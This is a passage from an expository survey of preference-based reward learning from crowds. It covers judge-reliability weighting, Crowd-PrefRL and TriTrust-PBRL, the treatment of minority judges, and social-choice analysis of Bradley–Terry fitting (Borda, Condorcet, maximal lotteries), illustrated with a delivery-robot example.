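An older method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating the judges' reliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to comparisons of language-model responses. The method uses its current estimates of the judges to calculate how probable each answer is for each pair. It then uses these probabilities to re-estimate each judge's reliability, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Each judge's reliability is recorded as a table rather than a single accuracy. The table shows how often the judge answers "first", "second" or "tie" for each possible correct answer, so it can reveal, for example, a judge who says "tie" to avoid committing.

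The procedure can settle on a poor solution, depending on where it starts. Many programs start from the majority vote. In our example this gives Anna an accuracy of 82% and the others 76%, because each judge's own vote counts towards the majority he or she is marked against. On those figures, Ben and Carla would still outvote Anna. With enough data, later rounds slowly widen the gap between her estimate and theirs, because the program uses probabilities instead of treating the majority's answers as certain. Parisi and colleagues found that starting from their own weights gave results at least as good as starting from the majority vote on all 17 real datasets they tested, although the "judges" were 33 machine-learning programs.

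Independence matters even more than the starting point. Judges are independent if, once we know the right answer, learning that Ben got it wrong tells us nothing about whether Carla did. Suppose instead that Ben and Carla always give the same answer, perhaps because they sit together, while each judge is still right 60% of the time. Their figure rises from 0.04 to 1, and the calculation gives each of them an accuracy of 100% and Anna 58%. The weighted answer would follow Ben and Carla and be right 60% of the time, well below the 79% that a majority vote of independent judges achieved. The same problem can arise among judges who never talk to each other, for example when a pedestrian is hard to see in a recording.

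### Crowd-PrefRL

Chhan and colleagues used the weights from Parisi and colleagues to train agents. Their system, Crowd-PrefRL, shows each pair of segments to the whole crowd, estimates each judge's reliability from how the judges' answers agree, and combines the answers into one label per pair. It then fits a reward model to the labels and trains the agent in the usual way.

All the judges were simulated. They shared the task's true reward but differed in how often they made mistakes, how well they noticed small differences in reward, and how much extra weight they gave to the end of a segment. Most had error rates between 15% and 40%. The researchers drew 100 random crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 judges) for a task in which a simulated figure learns to walk. The weighted labels had a lower error rate than majority-vote labels in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than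 four percentage points. The advantage was greater when the judges' error rates differed more. In nearly all the crowds, the weighted labels also had a lower error rate than the best single judge.

Chhan and colleagues tested whether a difference of a few points affects an agent's performance by training agents on three simulated movement tasks with labels from two crowds of 15. They had picked one crowd because weighting cut its label errors by about four points, and the other because weighting made little difference. With the first crowd, agents trained on weighted labels earned higher returns on all three tasks, and on two of them came close to agents trained on perfect labels. The differences were smaller with the second crowd. The researchers ran each experiment ten times and averaged the results after dropping the best two and worst two runs.

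The method requires every judge to answer every question. Fifteen answers about one pair could instead have covered 15 different pairs, and the experiments don't show which is the better use of people's time. Reducing the answers to one label also discards information, because a narrow win then counts as much as a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues address this by giving contested pairs less weight in training, though under their formula an evenly split pair still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

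### Learning rewards and reliability together

We can avoid asking everyone about every pair by estimating the scores and the judges in a single model. The usual way is to multiply the difference between the two scores by a number β for each judge:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(s(A) − s(B)))).

A β of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, 0 gives random answers and −1 gives systematically reversed answers. Judges no longer have to see the same pairs, because the scores connect their answers. If Anna's answers help show that one recording is much better than another, Ben's answer about a related pair is evidence of how reliable he is.

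In the earlier delivery example, where the weights gave F 2 points more than S and the judge chose S, a factor of 0.88 scaled the update. For a judge with a β of 0.5, the factor is 0.37. For a judge with a β of −1, it is −0.12, so the same answer pushes the rewards slightly towards F.

An alternative model, CrowdBT, assumes that a judge reverses a fixed share of answers, no matter how obvious the better behaviour is. The table compares the two kinds of unreliable judge.

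| Lead of the better item | Judge with β = 1 is right | Judge with β = 0.5 is right | Judge who reverses 20% of answers is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 64% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% | 80% |

A low β suits a judge who can't see fine differences, while a fixed rate of reversals suits one who sometimes presses the wrong key. The two models are almost indistinguishable on close pairs but differ on easy ones.

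Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, developed a fast way to fit the model with β and tested it on answers from real crowd workers, none of whom judged trajectories. In one dataset, 4,091 people made 250,249 judgements of which of two photographed people was older. In the other, 624 people made 11,763 comparisons of how difficult two passages were to read. Both datasets have an answer key, so the researchers could check what share of pairs each method ordered correctly.

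| Method | Faces | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all workers treated alike | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| CrowdBT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Shejole and colleagues' method | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On faces, modelling reliability gains only 0.2 percentage points. One likely reason is that the dataset's creators had already used test questions to remove bad workers. On passages, the gain is 1.5 to 2 points, and the older CrowdBT does best.

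Estimating reliability helped much more when the researchers added artificial bad workers to the face data. Some answered at random, some always chose the same side and some gave reversed answers. As their share rose to 44% of workers, plain Bradley–Terry got much worse, while the methods that estimate a β for each worker still performed well. In separate simulations with no reversed answers and few comparisons, Bradley–Terry did better than the methods that estimate reliability. When each worker gives few answers, estimating their reliability adds more error than it removes.

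These results suggest that reliability weights help when many of the workers are unreliable, but add little once the workers have been screened. The method also scores a fixed list of items. Shejole and colleagues did not use it to fit a reward model for unseen trajectories or to train an agent.

Another limit, Liu and colleagues point out, is that one fixed number per judge can't describe someone who is reliable about some things and not others. A judge who uses a wheelchair may notice that the delivery robot has blocked a dropped kerb when everyone else misses it, but be no better than average at judging the robot's speed. Some newer models let β vary with the type of question or the judge's background, but they need more answers from each judge.

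### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a source

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) brought the β model into the full training loop. Its method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns a neural reward model together with a trust value between −1 and 1 for each source of answers. A source's trust rises when its answers agree with the current reward model and falls when they contradict it. If a source answers at random, its trust moves towards zero and the system ignores it. If a source is consistently wrong, its trust becomes negative and the system inverts its answers. The sources can all judge different pairs, so the method avoids the main drawback of Crowd-PrefRL.

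Reversing every reward and every trust value leaves the model's predictions unchanged, as it did for Anna, Ben and Carla. An agent trained on the reversed rewards would learn to do the opposite of what the reliable judges want. Hosseini and colleagues therefore start with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in every source. The first update is then in effect a vote in which the largest consistent group sets the direction. They tested this with simulated judges and without an agent, counting how often the learned reward pointed the right way over 200 runs.

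| Four simulated sources | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts at large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

If the reward starts at random values, it already favours some behaviours before any judge has answered, and the trust values adapt to that initial preference. Starting the reward at zero avoids this, and the method then follows the majority, even when the majority is wrong. In tests with ten sources, the zero start succeeded about 99% of the time whenever reliable sources outnumbered reversed ones, and it failed once reversed sources were in the majority.

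The researchers then trained agents, again using only simulated judges. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four sources gave reversed answers. The agent trained with TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. The best competing method succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and the standard method almost never succeeded. The comparison somewhat favours TriTrust-PBRL, because none of the other methods tracked who gave each answer, and the more robust ones were designed to handle individual bad answers.

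A reversed source can be better than a random one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons and five sources, agents earned an average return of 263 with two reliable sources and three random ones. Replacing one of the random sources with a reversed one raised the return to 533. The advantage appeared in three of the four such pairings and disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

It is unclear how often real people give reversed answers by mistake. Someone who misreads the instructions and keeps picking the worse recording would give reversed answers, but so would a competent judge who wants something different from the others.

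### When a minority looks like a set of bad judges

The main objection to reliability weights is that they treat disagreement as evidence of incompetence. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, traces this to the assumption that each item has a single hidden label. Under that assumption, anyone who departs from the label must be unreliable.

For example, suppose that 70 judges want the delivery robot to be fast, 30 want it to keep its distance from people, and nobody ever makes a mistake. In half of the pairs, one recording is better in both respects, so everyone agrees, and in the other half the two aims conflict. The 30 then agree with the majority half the time, so they appear to be guessing and their weight is zero. If the aims conflict in 80% of the pairs, the 30 appear to be right only 20% of the time. Their weight is then about −1.4, and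 each of their votes for distance counts as a vote for speed.

The 70 would also win every contested pair under majority voting. But a plain Bradley–Terry fit to the individual answers would reflect the 70–30 split and produce only a modest gap between the scores. Reliability weights make the majority's preference look almost unanimous and widen the gap, so the agent may accept a lot of danger for a little extra speed.

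Parisi and colleagues analysed this situation as a "cartel" of judges who aim at a different target from everyone else, and counted it as an advantage that their method of weighting judges can completely remove a small cartel's influence. Chhan and colleagues describe the group as a minority with different goals but use the same mathematics, which does not depend on whether the group is malicious or has a reasonable point of view.

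Some evidence of the problem comes from real judges. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports that the Dawid–Skene model, applied to two sets of human safety ratings, treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence and concentrated its estimates on "unsafe". The study used the full spread of human answers as its standard, so it shows that the model erases disagreement, but not that the dissenters were right.

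#### Finding the minority

Crowd-PrefRL can sometimes detect a minority with a different aim instead of just outvoting it. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 judges of a one-legged hopping robot, of whom 11 wanted it to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. They trained the robot on an average of the two aims and had the judges compare 100 pairs of its trajectories at two stages of training. After 25,000 training steps, the judges' weights fell into two groups, with the minority's mostly below zero. After 100,000 steps, the two groups' weights were indistinguishable, because trajectories that went further also jumped higher and both groups gave the same answers.

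Chhan and colleagues repeated the test with 150 judges, split into a majority of 110 and a minority of 40. At the earlier stage, a standard clustering method found two groups without the number being set in advance. When the researchers then combined the answers within each group separately, about 1% of the labels were wrong for the minority and 0% for the majority. At the later stage, the clustering method found only one group.

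A designer can therefore find a minority only if the recordings include cases in which the aims conflict. If the designer finds no minority late in training, the groups agree about what the agent now does, but they may still disagree about what it should do in a new setting where going further means jumping lower.

The weights alone also can't distinguish a minority from a set of careless judges, since both may have weights near zero. Agreement within the group is more informative. Careless judges agree with each other no more often than chance, whereas the 30 who want distance always agree, far more often than their apparent accuracy of 50% would predict. But people who all miss the same hidden pedestrian also agree with each other, so agreement alone isn't enough to tell whether a group shares a value or a mistake.

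Hosseini and colleagues similarly warn that negative trust, which their own method uses, is appropriate only when judges share an underlying objective. Where people legitimately hold different values, they write, inverting a dissenting source's answers could override valid preferences. In that case, inverting the minority's answers is worse than ignoring them, because it treats them as evidence for what the minority opposes.

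Factual questions could help tell the cases apart. A designer could ask the dissenters which robot passed closer to the pedestrian and how long each delivery took. If they answer as accurately as everyone else and still prefer the slower robot, low reliability is a poor explanation for their choice.

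## The view that people want different things and the score is a vote

Suppose the judges make no mistakes and would give the same answers tomorrow, but want different things from the delivery robot. Of every 100 judges, 60 mainly want their parcels quickly, so they rank the fast recording (F) first, then the medium one (M), then the slow one (S). The other 40 often walk along the pavement the robot uses. They rank M first because it gives people room, then S, which gives people more room but holds up everyone behind the robot, and F last.

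On this third view, people disagree because they want different things, so there are no errors to average out and no bad judges to discount. The designer still needs one score per recording, and any way of getting one decides whose wishes count and how much. A reward learned from a crowd is then the result of an election, so we should ask which voting rule produced it. Social choice theory is the study of such rules.

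### The rule that Bradley–Terry fitting applies

The table shows what happens when judges see every pair equally often and the designer fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the answers.

| Pair | Judges who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| F over M | 60% | 42% |
| F over S | 60% | 78% |
| M over S | 100% | 82% |

F beats both M and S, so it is the Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to every other option in head-to-head comparisons. It is also the first choice of most judges. But the fitted scores are about 1.55 for M, 1.24 for F and 0 for S, so an agent trained on them would learn to drive like M. The model also predicts that M beats F 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

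M comes first because it has the highest Borda score, which is an option's average share of wins against the other options. M wins 40% of its comparisons with F and all of its comparisons with S, an average of 0.70. F's Borda score is 0.60 and S's is 0.20. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks options by their Borda scores when the number of options is finite, every pair is equally likely to be compared, data is unlimited, and the reward model can give each option any score. They also allow a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists.

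The proof starts at the best fit, where no small change to an option's score reduces the loss. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that, without the penalty, each option's predicted shares of wins add up to the same total as its actual shares. In the table, M's predicted shares (58% and 82%) and actual shares (40% and 100%) both add up to 140%. If option A has a higher fitted score than option B, the model predicts that A wins more than half of its contests with B and does better than B against each of the remaining options. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, so its actual total is higher too. An option's actual total is its Borda score multiplied by the number of opponents, so the fitted scores and Borda scores must rank the options in the same order.

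### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's answer but is missing from the data. Examples include the judge's aims, the instructions the judge received, facts the judge could see but the reward model can't, and lapses of attention.

The first view, that disagreement is noise, then becomes a special case. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context shifts people's opinions of each recording independently, with the same distribution of shifts for every recording, the Borda order normally matches the order of average utility (how much people value each outcome, averaged over everyone). Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition, but the delivery example does not, because opinions differ far more about F than about M.

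When the condition fails, comparisons can hide how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students, most of them from well-off families, on university applications. Most users would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a few badly need the information. The majority outvotes them, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

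No fitting method can fix this in general. The proof uses two populations in which everyone values option A at 0. In the first, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so A is better on average. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so no number of comparisons would tell them apart.

Borda voting also rewards dishonesty. The judges who want speed like F best, and if just over a third of them falsely said that they preferred S to M, M's Borda score would fall below 0.60 and F would come first.

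### How the choice of pairs changes the result

The theorem assumes that every pair comes up equally often. If judges see F against M three times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted scores become about 1.45 for F and 1.33 for M, so F comes first. The two tie when the ratio is two to one. If nobody compares F with M, M scores much higher, because it beats S every time and F beats S only 60% of the time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives another three-option example in which the fitted reward depends on which comparisons are in the dataset.

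Methods for choosing informative pairs can therefore affect the outcome of the vote as well as its precision. With the fitted scores above, a rule that favours pairs with close scores would choose F against M, and asking about that pair often enough would reverse the order.

The scores also depend on which recordings are in the pool. Without S, F beats M by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. Adding S puts M ahead, although nobody has changed their mind about F and M. Adding three near-copies of F then puts F back ahead, because M faces more opponents that usually beat it. The ranking could also change by accident during training, because as the agent improves, it stops producing recordings like S, and the comparison between F and M has more influence on the scores.

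A reward model's error also depends on its inputs, because it must give the same score to recordings whose inputs are identical. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide the error of a fitted reward into two parts. One part comes from merging options that judges can tell apart, and the other from comparisons that no single set of scores can reproduce. A more detailed representation reduces the first part but can increase the second. In tests on artificial data and on real opinions about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A detailed model could always give the same scores as a coarser one, so any rise in total error with added detail is probably due to how the models were fitted.

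### Criteria for a good voting rule

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by general criteria. The table applies five of them to the delivery example.

| Criterion | Requirement | Bradley–Terry fit to F, M and S |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity (Pareto optimality) | If everyone prefers A to B, A scores higher | Met, as M scores above S |
| Majority consistency | The first choice of more than half the judges scores highest | Broken, as F comes second |
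| Condorcet consistency | A Condorcet winner scores highest | Broken, as F comes second |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majority contests produce a complete ranking, the scores follow it | Broken, as F, M, S becomes M, F, S |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A third option doesn't affect the order of the other two | Broken, as F would beat M if S were absent |

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with five people and three colours, to argue for replacing the standard method with a maximal lottery. A maximal lottery, which the next section covers, is a random choice among options, with probabilities set so that no option beats it by majority on average.

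The one criterion that the standard method meets requires a flexible reward model. Many reward models for robots are weighted sums of a few features, such as speed and distance from people. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) found that with such models, pairwise majority consistency can fail even when judges compare every pair equally often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a counterexample from that work with six options. Every voter prefers one option to another, but the fitted reward ranks them the other way round because the weights that best fit the other comparisons force that order. The result holds for a broad class of loss functions, including the usual one. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* applies it where the voters are written principles, such as avoiding toxic language, so the reward model can give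 a higher score to a response that is worse by every principle. According to Dong and colleagues, later work restored both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency by reweighting the comparisons in the loss.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) points out that not every result about elections carries over to rewards. An election usually has a fixed list of candidates and needs one winner. A reward model must score trajectories that no judge has seen, based on comparisons from judges who each compared only a few pairs. The agent also uses the gaps between the scores as well as their order.

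### When each pair has only one judge

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why the standard method works well in practice if it breaks so many of these criteria. Their explanation is that developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair, since a second opinion would double the cost. Each option's recorded share of wins in a pair is then either 0% or 100%. An option that wins all its comparisons also has the highest Borda score, so the fit puts it first. They prove that under these conditions the method meets Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

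But the "majority" in this theorem is a majority of the recorded answers, and each pair has an answer from only one person. Suppose we pick a different judge at random for each of the three pairs in the delivery example. The method always follows the recorded answers, but F, the population's Condorcet winner, wins both of its comparisons and comes first only 36% of the time. M comes first 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the answers form a cycle and all three recordings get the same score.

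More recordings don't help. Suppose there are 100 recordings like F, 100 like M and 100 like S, and a randomly chosen judge compares each pair. A recording like M wins about 40 of its 100 comparisons with the fast recordings, all 100 with the slow ones and about half of those with its own kind, or about 190 in all. A recording like F wins about 170. The fit therefore puts the M recordings first on average, as Borda voting would. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because almost certainly no recording has beaten all the others.

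Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the good properties they prove are largely a side effect of saving money on judges. For projects that can afford several judges per pair, they suggest replacing the answers about each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others each one beats by majority. F has two such wins, M one and S none, so the order is F, M, S. With complete rankings, the rule meets the first four criteria in the table.

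This remedy needs many more answers and, like the single labels in Crowd-PrefRL, discards how close each vote was, so the gaps between the scores mean little. F now never loses, so it has no finite best score, and its lead over M depends on the penalty or stopping rule the programmer uses.

### When everyone agrees about safety

People who want a robot to achieve different things may still agree on what it must never do. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study what happens to this agreement when a designer pools people's answers. They call two trajectories a consistent pair if every judge would rank them in the same order. In the delivery example, M and S are a consistent pair, while F forms an inconsistent pair with each.

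In this model, each judge's reward combines a part that depends on the judge's own aims with a penalty K, the same for everyone, for each step at which the agent does something unsafe. Suppose a trajectory has L steps. If K is more than 2L times the largest personal reward or penalty possible at any step, no personal aim can make up for even one unsafe step. Every pair of one safe and one unsafe trajectory is then consistent. With 25 steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1, K must be more than 50.

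The paper's first theorem shows that, given unlimited data, the pooled reward model will score every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. If every judge prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, then A does at least as well as B against any third trajectory and also beats B directly. A therefore has a higher Borda score than B and, by the Borda theorem, a higher fitted score.

The guarantee is lost if some judges would accept a small risk for a much faster delivery, because the pair is then no longer consistent. The theorem also requires a flexible reward model, since a weighted sum of features can reverse even a unanimous preference. It guarantees the order of the scores but not the size of the gap between them. Every judge in the example prefers M to S, but the fitted model gives M only an 82% chance of winning. If the designer adds the learned reward to another reward, the gap may be too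 small to keep the agent safe.

#### When one group decides the whole order

Lin and Brown's second theorem concerns the pairs on which people disagree. If one group supplies a large enough share of the answers, the learned scores follow that group's ranking throughout, and the other groups no longer affect the order at all. The group's share must be greater than

(n − 1) / (n + m),

where n is the number of trajectories. To find m, take each inconsistent pair, count how many trajectories the group ranks between its two members, and use the smallest count.

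In the delivery example, n is 3. The group that wants speed ranks F and M next to each other, so m is 0 and the threshold is two thirds. This group gives 60% of the answers, just short of that. If its share is p, the Borda scores are p for F and 1 − p/2 for M, so F scores higher than M when p is above two thirds.

With many trajectories, the formula gives a much higher threshold. If n is 1,000 and m is still 0, a group needs 99.9% of the answers before the theorem applies. However, this condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a group may take over with a much smaller share.

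The score depends on the share of answers rather than the share of people, so a crowd worker who judges pairs all day has far more votes than one who stops after ten minutes. Unless the designer limits or reweights the answers, the people with the most time to spare will have the most influence.

#### Experiments with unequal groups

Lin and Brown tested the theorems with simulated judges who had different aims but the same safety rules. In one task, some judges wanted a simulated robot to stay still and others wanted it to run, but all wanted it to keep out of certain areas. The group that wanted it to stay still supplied ten times as many answers. The learned reward scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, as the first theorem predicts, but it scored behaviour that suited the larger group too highly.

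They then used the pooled reward to make an agent safe in a new task, by adding it to the task's own reward, which took no account of safety. They compared this with a method of their own that learns a range of skills from the crowd's answers instead of one reward. A neural network takes a set of answers from one judge and outputs a few numbers that represent the judge's apparent aims. A reward model and a low-level policy both take these numbers as input, so different numbers produce different behaviour. For a new task, a second policy learns which numbers to use at each moment, guided only by the task's own reward. The agent can choose only among behaviours that some judge would like, and since all the judges care about safety, those behaviours should all be safe.

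The table gives averages over six simulated environments. A task reward of 1 matches an agent trained with the true safety rules, and a violation score of 1 matches an agent that ignores safety.

| How the agent was trained | Task reward | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward and pooled reward, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Task reward and a reward learned from answers about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |
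| Lin and Brown's method (two versions) | 0.93, 0.92 | 0.03, 0.02 |

The pooled reward removed most of the violations but made the agent worse at its task, because it carried over what the judges wanted from other tasks. This problem disappeared when the judges' answers concerned only safety. Asking a separate question about safety seems the simplest solution where a designer can do so.

The researchers also tried different weights for the pooled reward. The agent was often unsafe when the weight was low, and when it was high, the agent was safe but did well only on tasks that suited the larger group. Giving one group ten times as many answers as the others reduced this approach's performance by at least 0.1, averaged over the weights, while Lin and Brown's method lost less than 0.02.

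The method was not always safer. In the Reach task, one version had more violations than the equally weighted combination (0.166 against 0.101). In a small test of choosing between chatbot responses, one simulated user gave 80% of the answers and another gave 20%. The method eliminated harmful choices in this test, but its task reward was 0.75, compared with 0.95 for an agent that ignored safety. Randomly flipping some of the judges' answers also led to more violations.

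The main limitation is that Lin and Brown built the agreement about safety into the simulated judges. The experiments show that such agreement can survive pooling, but not that real crowds agree about safety.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Separate rewards

The most direct remedy is to stop pooling answers and learn a separate reward for each group or judge, as Lin and Brown's method does. This suits a household robot, which can follow its owner's wishes. Learning separate rewards requires a record of who gave each answer, and more answers in total unless the groups share part of the model.

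A robot on a public pavement still needs a single standard. One proposal is to choose the behaviour that is best for the least satisfied group. In the delivery example, this would favour M if people's satisfaction depended only on rank, since M is nobody's last choice. But Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that most methods of this kind require designers to know which group each judge belongs to, and designers rarely do.

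#### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep a single reward model but have it estimate a range of scores for each option. An option that some judges love and others hate gets a wide range. The designer can then train the agent on the low end of each range, which steers it away from contested behaviour.

They tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses. Some labels marked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the reward model had no information about which criterion each label used. They then compared the models on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick chatbots. A standard reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs. The better version of the new method, using the low end of the range, did so in 13%. Its accuracy at recognising helpful responses was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard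 model.

The method can be used without knowing who the judges are or what they want. But it avoids everything controversial, whether or not the objectors have a good reason. It could reject information about a grant that a few students badly need, just as it could reject harmful advice.

#### Mixtures of experts

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several reward models, called experts. A router network assigns each expert a weight based on the trajectory, and the trajectory's score is the weighted average of the experts' scores. The experts and router are trained together on the comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, with an extra loss term that keeps the router from relying on a single expert.

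Unlike most work in this section, Yuan and colleagues' study used answers from real people about recorded agent behaviour. On six simulated walking and running tasks, with answers from 100 crowd workers, agents trained with four experts scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for the same design with one expert. When the researchers varied the number of workers but kept the number of comparisons the same, the two designs did about equally well with 10 workers, but the four-expert design was clearly better with 100. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to its ability to represent different people's criteria.

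The problem with this explanation is that the router's input includes the trajectory but not the judge, so the system still gives each trajectory one score. If 60 people prefer F to M and 40 prefer M to F, it can't satisfy both groups, however many experts it has. With enough data and flexibility, it would produce the same Borda order as any other single score.

The experts may instead help because different things matter in different trajectories, such as balance in one and speed in another, or because four experts have more adjustable parameters than one. When the researchers flipped an extra 30% of the labels at random, the mixture kept 88% of its original performance, compared with 74% for the single expert. Random flips don't reflect anybody's values, so at least some of the mixture's advantage doesn't come from representing different groups.

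#### Influence in proportion to group size

Kim and colleagues object that the standard method is winner-take-all. If 50.1% of people prefer one of two options, an agent that maximises the learned reward will always choose it, and a tiny shift in opinion would reverse its behaviour. They propose that an agent should choose each option at least roughly in proportion to the share of people who rank it first. They also want to limit how much a group can gain by lying, with the limit depending on the group's size.

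One rule that meets both requirements is to pick a judge at random and do what that judge likes best. But pooled percentages aren't always enough to apply it. In the earlier example, half the judges rank the recordings F, M, S and half rank them S, M, F, so every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 if half rank them M, F, S and half rank them S, F, M. Half the judges like F best in the first population, but none do in the second.

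Kim and colleagues' method therefore works out which populations could have produced the observed percentages, and then chooses a policy that suits them. In the main delivery example, only one population fits. Everyone prefers M to S, and F has 60% support against both, so 60% must like F best and 40% M. An exactly proportional robot would drive like F on 60% of its trips, like M on 40% and never like S. Xiao and colleagues propose a similar target and prove that the standard method doesn't always reach it.

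A proportional policy gives minorities some influence without the designer having to identify their members, but it considers only first choices. The 40 judges who like F least would have to put up with it on most trips, although everybody finds M acceptable. Proportionality is also a poor principle for safety. If 5% of judges like dangerous driving best, a proportional robot will drive dangerously on about one trip in 20. Kim and colleagues include a setting that moves the policy towards the Condorcet winner, but a designer would still need a separate rule for behaviour that is never acceptable.

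### In defence of Borda

M's win over F in the delivery example may count in Borda's favour. M is the first choice of 40 judges and the second choice of the other 60. F is the first choice of 60 and the last choice of 40. If a robot must drive the same way for everybody, many people would think M is the fairer choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Borda voting as generally favouring consensus options and smoothing over sharp disagreement. It suggests this could partly explain why chatbots trained on pooled comparisons often seem like a safe average.

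Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that an option's Borda score is essentially its average percentile in the judges' own rankings. Someone who hates an option can do no more than put it last, so a few people with extreme views can't dominate the result. The same limit works against people with a strong and reasonable need, such as the students who depend on the grant.

Whether M is better depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose the 60 judges who want speed would give F 10 points and M 9, while the other 40 would give F nothing and M 10. The average is then 9.4 for M and 6 for F, so Borda is right to choose M. But if the 60 would give F 10 points and M only 1, while the 40 would give F 8 and M 10, the averages are 9.2 for F and 4.6 for M. Borda still chooses M, because the rankings are the same in both cases.

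*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* defends the standard method more generally. It compares the trained model's average usefulness with the best that could be achieved for the same users. When the responses people judged come from the same distribution as the model's responses before training, the result can be nearly as good as the best possible. When the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless they differ extremely. This defence can't cover every population, because Siththaranjan and colleagues' counterexample shows that groups with opposite average preferences can produce identical comparisons. It must therefore rely on further assumptions about people's preferences or how their answers reflect them.

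## The view that comparisons should train the agent without a fixed score

Borda voting and the Copeland rule can rank different recordings first, but both give every recording a single score. The fourth view is that some populations have preferences that no set of scores can represent, and that an agent should then learn directly from the comparisons by practising behaviour that wins them.

Suppose 40 of 100 judges rank the fast recording of the delivery robot (F) first, the medium one (M) second and the slow one (S) last. Another 35 rank them M, S, F, and 25 rank them S, F, M. Every judge is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, with F preferred to M, M to S, and S to F.

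| Pair | Judges who prefer the first | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| F over M | 65% | 48% |
| M over S | 75% | 58% |
| S over F | 60% | 43% |

Whichever recording the designer picks, a majority prefers another. Scores that matched the majorities would have to place F above M, M above S, and S above F, which is impossible. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks M first because M has the highest Borda score (0.55, against 0.525 for F and 0.425 for S). The fit underestimates the majority's share by 17 percentage points on all three pairs and predicts the wrong winner in two of them.

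More data or a larger network wouldn't help. Dong and colleagues point out that the log-odds around a loop add up to zero in any Bradley–Terry model, but here they add up to about 2.1. Dong and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the resulting error, which grows with the square of this sum.

Dong and colleagues also cite a result that cycles become almost certain as the number of judges grows, but this can't be true of every population. If every judge had an ideal speed and liked a recording less the further it was from that ideal, nobody would put M last, and the majorities could not form a cycle. The cycle in the example depends on the 25 judges who prefer both extremes to M.

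### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery, as mentioned earlier, is a random choice that no option beats on average. To find it for the example, call the three probabilities f, m and s. F beats M by a margin of 30 points (65 minus 35), M beats S by 50 and S beats F by 20. Against the lottery, the average margins are then

- 30m − 20s for F,
- 50s − 30f for M,
- 20f − 50m for S.

In a three-way cycle, all of these must be zero. Then m is two thirds of s by the first equation, and f is five thirds of s by the second. The probabilities are therefore in the ratio 5 : 2 : 3, or 50% for F, 20% for M and 30% for S. As a check, the table shows how often each option beats the lottery, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

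| Option | Wins against F | Wins against M | Wins against S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.5 × 50% = 25% | 0.2 × 65% = 13% | 0.3 × 40% = 12% | 50% |
| M | 0.5 × 35% = 17.5% | 0.2 × 50% = 10% | 0.3 × 75% = 22.5% | 50% |
| S | 0.5 × 60% = 30% | 0.2 × 25% = 5% | 0.3 × 50% = 15% | 50% |

A maximal lottery is a Nash equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each choose a lottery and try to win more comparisons than the other. If both choose it, neither can do better by switching while the other keeps to it. The minimax theorem guarantees that at least one maximal lottery exists for any table of percentages. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so with the previous section's 60–40 population the robot would drive like F on every trip.

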